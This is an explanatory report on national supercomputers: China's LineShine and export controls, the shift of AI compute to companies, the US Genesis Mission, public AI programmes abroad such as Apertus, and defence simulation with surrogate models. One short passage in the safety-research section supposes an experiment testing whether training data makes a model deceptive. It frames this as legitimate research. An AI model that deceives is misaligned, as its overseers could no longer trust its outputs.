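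### What LineShine shows about export controls

LineShine has 45,360 LX2 processors and no separate AI chips. Each processor has 304 cores based on Armv9, a chip architecture from the British company Arm, and each core has a small unit for matrix calculations. Nobody has disclosed who designed or made the LX2. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026) reports that one research firm attributes the chip to Huawei, and names SMIC's 7 nm-class process as the obvious candidate for making it, since export controls rule out TSMC and EUV machines. No one has taken a chip apart to confirm this inference.

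LineShine uses little fast memory, which is what China finds hardest to get. Each LX2 has 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory but only 32 gigabytes of fast memory beside the processor, compared with 80 on an H100. All the fast memory in LineShine would be enough for about 18,000 H100s. Cozma thinks this memory probably isn't conventional HBM and may be a Chinese alternative.

A machine like this also needs few chips. LineShine has two dies in each processor, or about 91,000 logic dies in total, while the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 need about 3 million. A national project can tolerate poor yields and high costs when it needs so few dies. LineShine is therefore good evidence that export controls haven't kept China from building a first-rate machine for science, but much weaker evidence about whether China can make AI chips by the million.

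LineShine is also an inefficient way to use power for AI. It draws 42 megawatts, and its rated speed at 16 bits is about the same as that of 11,000 H100s, which would need roughly 14 to 20 megawatts in a data centre.

The controls probably don't fully explain why LineShine lacks AI chips, since other Chinese machines have them. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which trained scientific AI models on LineShine, also used CNIS, a Chinese machine with eight accelerators in each of its 5,632 nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer). The November list includes a new China Telecom system with accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

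CNIS isn't on the TOP500. Chinese centres stopped submitting their fastest machines in about 2021 or 2022, apparently to avoid American attention and sanctions, so LineShine's appearance in June doesn't show when China reached this level. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones on the November list, and the Chinese figure is certainly too low. Tom's Hardware suggests that LineShine was submitted because it has no Western parts that Washington could cut off and because its builders reportedly used no public money, which makes disclosure less risky.

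### Who owns AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to count AI machines directly. They searched company announcements, news reports and the TOP500 list for systems that had AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They found about 500, dating from 2019 to early 2025.

Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leader in 2019. A Chinese public machine, Sunway OceanLight, had overtaken it by 2021, and Oak Ridge's Frontier led in 2022 and 2023. Then Meta took the lead, followed by xAI with its first Colossus cluster. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

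The performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles every two years:

2.7 ÷ 1.9 = 1.42 a year, and 1.42² ≈ 2

Most of the difference is due to spending. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, and Colossus had cost about $7 billion by March 2025. Companies also build dozens of such machines because they have millions of users to serve, while a government usually builds a few for research.

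About 75% of the performance was located in the United States and 15% in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be prominent in supercomputing, had become marginal. But a machine's location is a poor guide to who uses it, because customers elsewhere can rent it.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably overstates the public share. The shift towards companies is too large for these gaps to explain, but the exact percentages may be wrong. For example, China's share appeared to reach 40% at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues aren't sure it did.

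These shares are also nearly two years old. Colossus 2 alone now has more computing power than the 850,000 H100-equivalents that all the American machines in the dataset had in March 2025.

The newest TOP500 gives a rough way to update the public share. El Capitan had 22% of the computing power of Colossus, which then had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, so it equals about 44,000 H100s. The 500 machines on the November list have a combined Linpack score of 19.57 exaflops. If they all had El Capitan's ratio of AI speed to Linpack speed:

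19.57 ÷ 1.809 × 44,000 ≈ 480,000 H100-equivalents

That is 2.4% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and it includes company machines such as Eagle. The assumption overstates the computing power of the 209 listed systems with no accelerators and understates that of systems with the newest AI chips. The list also leaves out an unknown number of Chinese public machines. Even so, the public share of the world's AI computing power is probably a few per cent, well below the 15% in the dataset.

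### Announced and running machines

The US Energy Department is trying to narrow the gap with machines that use the same chips as the AI companies. The largest planned one is Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. Its smaller companion, Equinox, will have 10,000. Dividing the 16-bit rating of the B200, the standard Blackwell chip, by the H100's gives the conversion, which is the same at 8 bits:

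2,250 ÷ 989 = 2.275 H100-equivalents per chip

Solstice: 100,000 × 2.275 ≈ 230,000

Equinox: 10,000 × 2.275 ≈ 23,000

Together they would have about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2. When Nvidia announced them in October 2025, it gave their combined speed as 2,200 exaflops, a thousand times LineShine's Linpack score. That figure is barely comparable with a Linpack score, because it counts 4-bit operations and assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

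| Machine | State in early December 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | Running | 1,500,000 | 100% |
| Solstice, Argonne | Announced | 230,000 | 15% |
| El Capitan, Livermore | Running | 44,000 | 3% |
| Equinox, Argonne | Announced | 23,000 | 1.5% |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | Running | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Running | Under 17,000 | About 1% |
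| Horizon, Texas | Open to early users | 9,000 | 0.6% |

The figure for LineShine uses its 8-bit speed because the unit is based on 8-bit speed. LineShine's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, so it suits inference better than training. At 16 bits, LineShine is as fast as 11,000 H100s.

Of the four machines that the department announced for Argonne and Oak Ridge in October 2025, only Lux is known to be running. In May 2026 Oak Ridge expected it to be operational by July (GovCIO Media, 2026, *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*), but it opened in November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Lux, one of two machines in a $1 billion deal, uses AMD's MI355X chips and entered the TOP500 at No. 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The estimate in the table is based on that rank. South Korea's new HANGANG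 is at No. 12 with 0.34 exaflops, so Lux must have scored less, which suggests it has fewer than about 7,000 chips.

Discovery, the other machine in the AMD deal, is due to arrive at Oak Ridge in 2028 and open to users in 2029. Nvidia was still helping Argonne build Solstice and Equinox in May 2026. Equinox had been due in the first half of that year, but it had presumably not opened by 20 November, because Amir describes Lux as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Solstice isn't on the November TOP500. Its chips would have a combined 64-bit speed of about 4 exaflops, probably enough for first place, so it was either unfinished or not submitted.

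More public machines are on the way. Horizon, at the University of Texas, is the most powerful academic supercomputer in the country. Its first users started in November, according to Yarbrough's *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (2026). The university planned for it to have about 4,000 Blackwell chips. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) announced two machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

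El Capitan is probably still the strongest public machine for AI among those known to be running. It would need about 11 months for a training run of Grok 4's size at 40% utilisation, while LineShine would need more than three and a half years. Even with no other users, neither could finish within nine months, after which a training run stops being worthwhile.

### Networks and storage

A supercomputer for science and an AI data centre also move data differently. In a weather simulation, each node handles one patch of the atmosphere and exchanges small messages with its neighbours at every step. The whole machine waits for the slowest message, so designers try hard to avoid delays. Each hop through LineShine's network takes about a microsecond, and the machine's operating system keeps background tasks off the cores that are calculating. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the brain,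 reports that the network connections are inside the processor package, where they can read both kinds of memory directly.

Training a large language model involves sending much larger blocks of data among the chips that share the work on one layer. AI data centres therefore have very fast links within each group of chips and slower ones between groups. A Blackwell chip can send about 900 gigabytes a second to the other 71 chips in its rack. An LX2 can send 100 gigabytes a second into LineShine's network and has no faster links to a smaller group of chips. Large models would run less efficiently on LineShine for this reason alone.

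Storage is usually a bigger concern for science than for AI. LineShine has 200 petabytes of storage and is due to get up to 1,000. A simulation that saves the entire contents of LineShine's memory writes 13 petabytes, so the present system could hold only 15 such copies. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, so the same system could hold 5,000 copies. Companies need far more space for video and for the stored results of users' conversations than for text.

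### Sharing the machine

Scientists submit jobs to a supercomputer's queue, stating how many nodes they need and for how long. A program called a scheduler starts each job when enough nodes are free. This keeps the machine busy and lets hundreds of projects share it, but most jobs have to be short. Dongarra describes a drug-screening calculation on 20,480 of LineShine's nodes that took 22.6 hours, and a forecasting cycle on 20,000 nodes that took two hours. Training the AI model Grok 4 took much longer, an estimated 102 days.

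On a national supercomputer, a research team can split a long training run into many short jobs, saving the model after each one and reloading it for the next, but it has to queue again every time. Serving a model to the public is harder still. Users expect an answer within seconds at any hour, so the operator has to set chips aside permanently. A company can assign 100,000 chips to one run for months if its managers agree, but a national laboratory that did the same would have to turn away nearly all its other users.

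Software is another obstacle. The five fastest machines on the TOP500 use five different processor designs, and researchers have to adapt their programs to each. LineShine runs PyTorch, the usual toolkit for AI, but making it run fast takes specialist work. Dongarra reports that new code for *attention*, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens with one another, ran almost 14 times as fast on average as the best earlier version. A team without specialists might have used a small fraction of the machine's power. This is a good reason to buy the same chips as the AI companies, as Argonne is doing, because researchers can then use the software those companies have already tuned.

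### Replacement

Governments also keep their machines for longer. Fugaku is six years old and still in the top ten, and it remains third on HPCG, a test that depends more on memory and communication than on arithmetic. For simulations, an old machine with a well-balanced design can stay useful for years. AI machines fall behind much faster. The leading AI supercomputers have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, so one that matched the leader on its first day and then stayed the same for five years would end up with about a hundredth of the leader's performance:

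2.5^5 ≈ 98

Government buying is also slow. Development of LineShine's hardware began in 2023, three years before the machine appeared on the TOP500, and Discovery will take about three years from announcement to delivery. In that time, a company can build a gigawatt site and start replacing the chips in an older one.

The Energy Department has tried to shorten procurement with Lux, a machine that Oak Ridge is leasing instead of buying. Oak Ridge supplies the data, building, power and cooling. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the department now skips the long procurement process and makes a deal that suits both sides. Leasing could also make it easier to replace the chips after a few years. But fewer companies get a chance to compete for the contract, and the laboratory may have to give the machine back while scientists still need it.

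## What do national supercomputers contribute to civilian AI?

National supercomputers support a lot of AI research, though they have little to do with the most capable models. Scientists use these machines to train specialised models, generate data that companies don't have, and build language models whose training data anyone can inspect.

### From application to queue

A scientist who wants a large amount of time on Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine, usually applies to INCITE. This Energy Department programme awards up to 60% of the time on the department's largest machines for open science, and researchers from any country can apply. The process takes most of a year:

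1. The team gets a small trial award and uses it to show that its code runs efficiently on many nodes.
2. Between April and June it submits a proposal that sets out the scientific question and the computing time needed to answer it.
3. Outside scientists judge the research, and specialists check whether the code can make good use of the machine.
4. The programme announces its awards in November, and the winners can start in January.

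Awards come in *node-hours*, the number of nodes multiplied by the hours they run. Suppose a team wins 500,000 node-hours. A 12-hour job on 500 nodes uses 6,000, so the team can run 83 such jobs. A Frontier node is about 1.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so renting the same computing power at $2 per H100-hour would cost about $1.5 million. At 40% utilisation, the award would cover a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/450 of the computation used to train Grok 4.

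The team then has to queue. Oak Ridge favours large jobs, since small ones could run elsewhere. Jobs on 91 nodes or fewer are limited to two hours, and even the largest are limited to 12. Before a job that needs all of Frontier's roughly 9,400 nodes can start, the scheduler must keep nodes empty as earlier jobs finish. If those jobs end evenly over 12 hours, each node sits idle for six hours on average, which wastes about 56,000 node-hours. The scheduler recovers some of that time by running short jobs on the idle nodes.

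The long wait for an award is a bigger problem for AI researchers than for most scientists. In the seven months between INCITE's deadline and the start of its awards, the compute used to train frontier models grows about 2.5-fold, and the model a team proposed to study may be out of date. Centres reserve some hours for requests that need a quicker decision. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, is faster still for companies working on AI. It aims to answer requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours in two working days and larger ones in four to ten.

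Taxpayers pay for these hours, which scientists get for free. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost the British government £225 million, or about $300 million, and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If it runs for five years and its chips are busy 80% of the time, each hour of chip time costs about $1.60, excluding any running costs not covered by that budget. At 50%, the cost rises to $2.50. A public machine can therefore be cheaper than renting, but only if it is rarely idle.

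### Data, instruments and simulations

Public centres have scientific data, experiments that produce more of it, and machines with the 64-bit precision that simulations need. They also make computing cheaper for researchers, but a government could do that with vouchers for a commercial cloud.

Weather forecasting is the clearest example. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts used its supercomputers to produce ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 that combines old observations with a physical model. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of ERA5 data in about four weeks, using only 32 chips. In 2023 GraphCast beat the Centre's main forecasting system on 90% of the measures in DeepMind's comparison. DeepMind, a private company, relied on decades of public observation and simulation to build the model.

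Researchers can also use simulations to train a *surrogate model*, a neural network that predicts a simulation's result without doing all its calculations. One planned American project, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours. That is more than 11,000 a second, far too many for detailed physical calculations. A surrogate is reliable only for conditions similar to its training data, so engineers still need the slow simulation to check unusual cases.

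Experiments also benefit from a nearby supercomputer. A powerful X-ray source can produce data faster than people can examine it, and a model that analyses the images during the experiment can help scientists decide what to measure next. A commercial cloud could run the same model, but a national laboratory already has the instrument, the data and the people who understand both.

### The Genesis Mission

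The United States is trying to bring all these resources together in the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs it under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science. The stated goal, according to the department's *Genesis Mission* site, is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

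The order requires the department to build a shared platform that gives researchers access to supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models for particular fields, AI agents and automated laboratories. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show a first version working on at least one national problem. It must also vet users and set rules for who owns discoveries made with the platform.

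The platform's main component is the American Science Cloud. At present, a scientist who wants to combine data from one laboratory with a supercomputer at another may need two accounts, two security approvals and a way to move the files. The cloud is meant to provide a single login and a common interface that lets programs find data, start simulations and use trained models. In slides from March 2026, the Department of Energy listed 17 initial partners for the cloud's infrastructure, including Oak Ridge's supercomputing centre and a digital copy of a fusion experiment. A separate group of laboratories, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, builds models and prepares data for them.

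A common interface is particularly useful for AI agents. An agent can propose a material, simulate it, read the result and choose the next one to try. If it needs 100 simulations in a row, a six-hour queue for each adds 25 days of waiting, while a five-minute queue adds about eight hours. Agents also need a language model that responds immediately, so Argonne is developing a service that keeps models running.

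Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the department had already built some workflows in which supercomputers run experiments on their own and adjust them based on the results (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that a year later, agents were in use across the national laboratories and the department was working towards a wider network. Their use is an early sign of adoption, but it doesn't show that agents have produced better science.

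### Who pays for the machines

The order came with no money, and the department has relied on companies to supply new hardware. The department hosts Lux and Discovery, the two AMD-based machines, while the companies provide the hardware and capital, and both sides share the computing power, according to an official cited in Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). Argonne's Solstice, which Nvidia and Oracle are helping to build, also involves industry investment and industry uses, according to Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer*.

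This lets the department get new chips without asking Congress for the full price. But scientists gain less from such a machine than its size suggests. If the companies took half the time on Solstice, public research would get the equivalent of 115,000 H100s instead of the full 230,000. How the hours are divided therefore matters as much as the number of chips, especially when a company wants the machine for a long training run and hundreds of research teams are waiting.

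Companies have also offered credits, software and staff. The Department of Energy (2026) valued these commitments at more than $800 million in July 2026, and its *FACT SHEET* (2026) put them at $2.5 billion by November. These totals are hard to compare with a research budget because they combine cash with computing time, access to models and expertise.

Microsoft promised to contribute $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. If researchers spent all the credits on H100s at $2 an hour, they could keep about 760 running for all three years. That would be valuable to a few dozen university groups, but it is a tiny fraction of what Microsoft rents to AI companies.

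### The projects and the $5 billion

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research teams using AI to work on its list of national challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks and selected 278 projects in July. That is about 6% of submissions, but the success rate may have been somewhat higher because some submissions were probably letters of intent for the larger awards, whose full proposals were due later. By the department's count in November, the portfolio had grown to 297 projects at 369 institutions.

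Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. The teams get money and access to the shared platform. However, selection only began negotiations, and the department kept the right to withdraw.

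A Phase I award gives a team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to try AI on one research task and measure whether it helps. The department then decides whether the team can compete for a Phase II award, normally worth $6–15 million over three years. In October the department announced another $159 million for Phase II projects, as Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

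Stopping projects that fail an early test is a sensible way to spend money on a new method. But the teams measure their own results, and those that report a large benefit can compete for about ten times as much money. The department would learn more if someone outside the teams repeated a sample of the tests.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a much larger figure in July, when he announced that federal commitments to expand the mission exceeded $5 billion. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) describes the money as research investment across more than 15 agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services. Some of it may therefore be money those agencies would have spent on research anyway.

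The US Department of Energy announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025, including $40 million for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for the models consortium. Zhang found that the package mixed new projects with older ones, some of which had opened for applications in 2024. Congress had provided part of the money several months before the mission existed.

Critics worry that the mission takes funds from other science. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, supported Genesis at the December hearing but pointed out that the administration had proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 7%, cancelled billions of dollars in grants and fired scientists. Concerns about the rest of the department's science budget also came up in AIP's interview with Gil, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Spending records for whole research fields from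 before and after the launch would help settle whether Genesis is taking funds from other science, which the number of projects with a Genesis label can't show.

### Can it double research productivity?

After a year, the department can cite Lux, the American Science Cloud, the project portfolio and the agents in its laboratories, all of which are tools or research in progress. The department celebrates bringing Lux online in less than a year, but the plan in October 2025 was to do so within six months.

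It is too early to expect much from the new projects. A nine-month project selected in July 2026 can't finish before spring 2027. The department describes its own examples in the future tense, saying that GridFM 2.0 will simulate a billion scenarios and that another project, Prometheus, will apply AI to every stage of a nuclear plant's life. At Savannah River National Laboratory, researchers are using AI to study the gases released when nuclear waste is turned into glass, and the lab's director expects this to reduce downtime. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has been much bolder, telling Reuters in 2025 that AI computing would lead to practical ways of harnessing fusion within two or three years, and that he hoped most cancers would become manageable conditions within five to eight years.

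Gil told Congress that AI models already make some work 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Such figures can be accurate for one step and still say little about a whole project. If a fraction p of a project's time goes to steps that AI makes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If simulation takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it 1,000 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.4 times faster. To double the project's speed, AI has to speed up steps that take more than half the time, which in many fields would have to include laboratory work, safety approval or construction. This is a good reason for the mission to invest in automated laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* lists 14 projects on robotics and automation.

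The goal also needs a baseline. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that American research productivity had been falling by about 5% a year, because each advance took more researchers than the last. If that continued for ten years, productivity would drop to about 60% of today's level. AI would then have to multiply it by nearly three and a half to reach double today's level.

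When members of Congress asked how to judge the mission, Gil named computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists adopt them. All four could improve a great deal without any rise in productivity. The order calls for more, including a yearly report to the president on measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes, but it doesn't require the department to make the report public.

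Because so many teams apply, the department could run a better test by comparing those that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly missed one, and counting how many of each group's results other scientists confirmed or used. It could also choose winners at random among proposals with similar scores. Either method would separate the programme's effect from the general improvement in AI, which also helps the losing teams.

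### Research computing in other programmes

The Genesis Mission focuses on problems chosen by the government. The *National AI Research Resource* (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, is meant to help researchers in all fields. It collects time on public machines and donations from companies, then awards them to individual projects. Nvidia initially offered $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. By August 2025, the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams.

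A federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the National AI Research Resource over six years. The pilot had to start with existing budgets and company donations, which gave companies some say in what researchers had to work with. The National Science Foundation has since added public computing power by funding the new Horizon supercomputer in Texas, as Yarbrough notes. In August 2025 it also joined Nvidia in a $152 million project at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for scientists. Sharing one trained model among thousands of researchers is a much better use of scarce chips than having each group train its own.

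Europe has spread its resources more widely. By October 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 *AI factories* in 16 countries. These centres combine access to a supercomputer with data, training and technical help, mainly for researchers and small companies. This gives many countries local expertise but divides the budget among many sites.

LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland, is one of the most productive national supercomputers for civilian AI. Finnish researchers used it to train the Poro and Viking models for Nordic languages, and the Allen Institute trained part of its first OLMo model there. LUMI's AMD chips date from 2021 and were old for AI by 2026. In December 2024, EuroHPC chose LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, with a project budget of about €612 million and a planned start around the beginning of 2027. The new machine and its users will need new software work even if AMD supplies the chips again.

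Japan and India have both made it easier for companies to take part. A national research institute in Japan runs ABCI 3.0 and sells time on it to companies as well as scientists. Japanese researchers used an earlier version of the machine to make Swallow, by training Meta's Llama 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, mostly Japanese text. This extra training took about 4×10^22 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version, a small fraction of the compute Meta had used to train the original.

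Approved private companies own most of the chips in India's programme, and the government pays part of the price when researchers and start-ups rent them. By late 2025 the scheme covered more than 38,000 chips, at an average price of about ₹65, or $0.75, an hour. The government granted one start-up, Sarvam AI, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build Indian language models. Subsidised rental avoids the delays of public construction and lets suppliers replace old chips, but the government has less control over capacity when the contracts end.

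The table compares the main public machines in these programmes, along with Switzerland's Alps. LUMI's figure uses its 16-bit speed, because its chips have no 8-bit mode for decimal numbers.

| Machine | AI chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | 24,000 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200s | 10,800 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200s | 6,100 |
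| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 5,400 |
| LUMI, Finland | About 11,900 AMD MI250Xs | 4,600 |

All five together equal about 51,000 H100s, slightly fewer than the 53,000 needed to finish a training run of Grok 4's size in nine months. Expansion plans are unlikely to change this. Britain intends to increase its public AI computing power 20-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year, while the world's stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If Britain meets its target and the world's stock keeps growing at that rate, Britain's public share of the world's AI computing power would fall by about 95% by 2030.

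Public ownership doesn't make these countries independent of American suppliers either. Every chip in the table is an American design made by TSMC. *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports on another 35 Nvidia-based machines for Europe. The short-lived US diffusion rule of January 2025 put Greece and Luxembourg among the countries with limited access to chips, a month after EuroHPC had chosen both to host AI factories. The limit was too high to stop either project, but the rule showed how quickly a foreign government could change the terms on which European countries buy chips.

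### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is the best example of what one of these machines can do for language models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre in Lugano and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives:

6 × 70×10^9 × 15×10^12 = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

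The team's technical report gives a slightly higher figure, 6.74×10^24, partly because the rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention. The run used up to 4,096 of the GH200 chips in Alps and took about 6 million GPU-hours:

6,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1,465 hours, or 61 days

That time excludes interruptions and implies a utilisation of about 32%, near the bottom of the normal range for large runs. Renting the same chip time at $2 an hour would have cost $12 million.

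Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, took about 74 times as much compute to train. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, frontier training runs had passed the size of Apertus more than two and a half years before its release. Even using all of Alps at the same utilisation, the Swiss team would have needed nearly five years for a run of Grok 4's size.

Apertus did about as well as its compute would suggest. In the team's tests of general knowledge and reasoning, it scored close to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before either model had been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters and was trained on about the same amount of text, which Meta reported took 7 million H100-hours. A public centre can evidently carry out a run of this size as efficiently as a large company. But Meta had released its model 14 months earlier, and stronger open-weight models had appeared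 since.

The Swiss team also published the training code, the methods for rebuilding the dataset, and copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training, so other researchers can study how its abilities developed. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. The team removed pages from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even when it had copied those pages before the request. A commercial developer has little reason to accept such restrictions if its competitors don't.

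The project also avoided the usual allocation process. The Swiss AI Initiative, which includes the two universities, had started in late 2023 with a block of 10 million GPU-hours on Alps. A team that had to compete for a new award every year and queue for 12-hour jobs would have found it much harder to plan a run that took 38% of the machine for two months. In 2022, a large international group had already trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model on 384 chips of France's Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM took about 4×10^23 FLOP, and Apertus used around 17 times as much three years later.

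### Safety research and independent testing

Many important questions about AI don't need a frontier training run. Suppose researchers want to know whether a certain kind of training data makes a model deceptive. They could train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, then repeat the run with different data:

6 × 8×10^9 × 100×10^9 = 4.8×10^21 FLOP

Each version would take about 13 hours to train on 256 H100s at 40% utilisation. Isambard-AI has enough chips to train 21 versions at once, so a team could have a full set of results the next day. The team could then repeat the experiment with different random starting values to check whether the effect was real. University groups with a few dozen chips often have to skip that step.

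Testing an existing model takes even less computing power. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^20 FLOP to answer 10,000 questions, writing 50,000 tokens for each. Even at 10% utilisation, that is about 280 H100-hours, or $560 at the rental price used above. Longer tests with agents need more computing power, but a national machine could still run thousands of them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has access to Isambard-AI for its research.

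Researchers can also use public machines to study the inner workings of models too large for their own computers. The National Science Foundation funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs large open-weight models at an Illinois supercomputing centre. Researchers can use it to read and change a model's internal values while the model runs. Commercial providers usually return only the model's answers, which are enough to find a dangerous behaviour but rarely to explain it.

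Small experiments have a serious limit, because some behaviour may appear only in more capable models. Public researchers can study such behaviour in the best open-weight models, which are a few months behind the leading closed ones. More public chips wouldn't help much with studying the closed models, because independent testers can't examine them unless the company that holds the weights agrees or a law requires it.

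## What do national supercomputers contribute to defence AI?

National supercomputers matter more to defence than to civilian AI, because governments use them to simulate nuclear weapons that they no longer test. AI can make parts of that work much faster. But for language models, armed forces depend on the same few companies as everyone else, and their main difficulty is getting the models onto classified networks.

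### Simulation in place of testing

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 (Keating, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Vox, 2026). Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to assess ageing warheads without detonating them. Under a programme called *stockpile stewardship*, they test materials and components, compare the results with records of old explosions, and simulate how the whole weapon would behave. The programme produces a formal assessment each year of whether the weapons still meet military requirements, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship* (2025).

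Physicists used computers for this work long before testing ended. In 1943, Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman raced a team of human calculators against IBM punch-card machines at Los Alamos. The people kept pace for two days, then fell behind as they tired.

The main machine today is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Wrap up* (Salem, 2024) reported that officials planned to move it onto the classified network in mid-March 2025. It began classified production work that September. It can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution, according to the laboratory's annual report (2026). Lynx, a smaller cluster for stewardship, followed in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

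Livermore also uses simulation to design new warheads. The W87-1, due to enter production in fiscal year 2033, will be the first modern American warhead made entirely of newly manufactured parts, and the laboratory expects to certify it without a nuclear test. This relies more heavily on simulation than maintaining an old warhead does.

### How a surrogate model works

Machine learning came into the weapons programme as a way to get more out of expensive simulations. In 2019 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combined several early experiments into one project, Vidya, to make the design process more efficient. The most useful tool is the surrogate model, the same kind of neural network that civilian scientists use in place of slow simulations. Researchers build and use one in four steps:

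1. They choose which inputs to vary and over what range, then run the exact simulation for hundreds or thousands of combinations.
2. They train the network on most of the results.
3. They compare its predictions with simulations that they kept out of the training data.
4. They use the network to search a large number of designs, and run the exact simulation again on the best ones.

Gonzales, Schotthöfer and Hauck (2026), in *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport*, did the first three steps for two public test problems about how radiation moves through materials. One is a simplified nuclear reactor, and the other is a hohlraum, the small cavity that surrounds the fuel capsule in some laser-fusion experiments. They trained on 494 simulations of the reactor and 592 of the hohlraum, and kept back another 107 and 128 for the final test. The surrogates ran 90 to 4,400 times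 faster than the high-resolution simulation and, in almost all cases, were more accurate than the usual shortcut of running the exact method on a coarser grid.

A surrogate is more useful if it also estimates its own uncertainty. In *Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations*, Anderson, Spears and colleagues (2020) at Livermore used 92,630 fusion simulations with nine inputs. They repeated each prediction 1,000 times with random parts of the network switched off, which gave a spread of answers. They then adjusted how much of the network to switch off so that a 90% range would contain the true result about 90% of the time in simulations the network hadn't seen.

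The time saved depends on how many designs a team wants to search. Suppose it wants to compare 100,000 designs, and each needs one high-resolution run on El Capitan:

100,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 588 days

Now suppose a surrogate runs 1,000 times faster. The team uses 500 exact runs to train it, 100 to test it and 50 to check the best designs it finds. The search itself takes as long as another 100 runs:

(500 + 100 + 50 + 100) ÷ 170 ≈ 4.4 days

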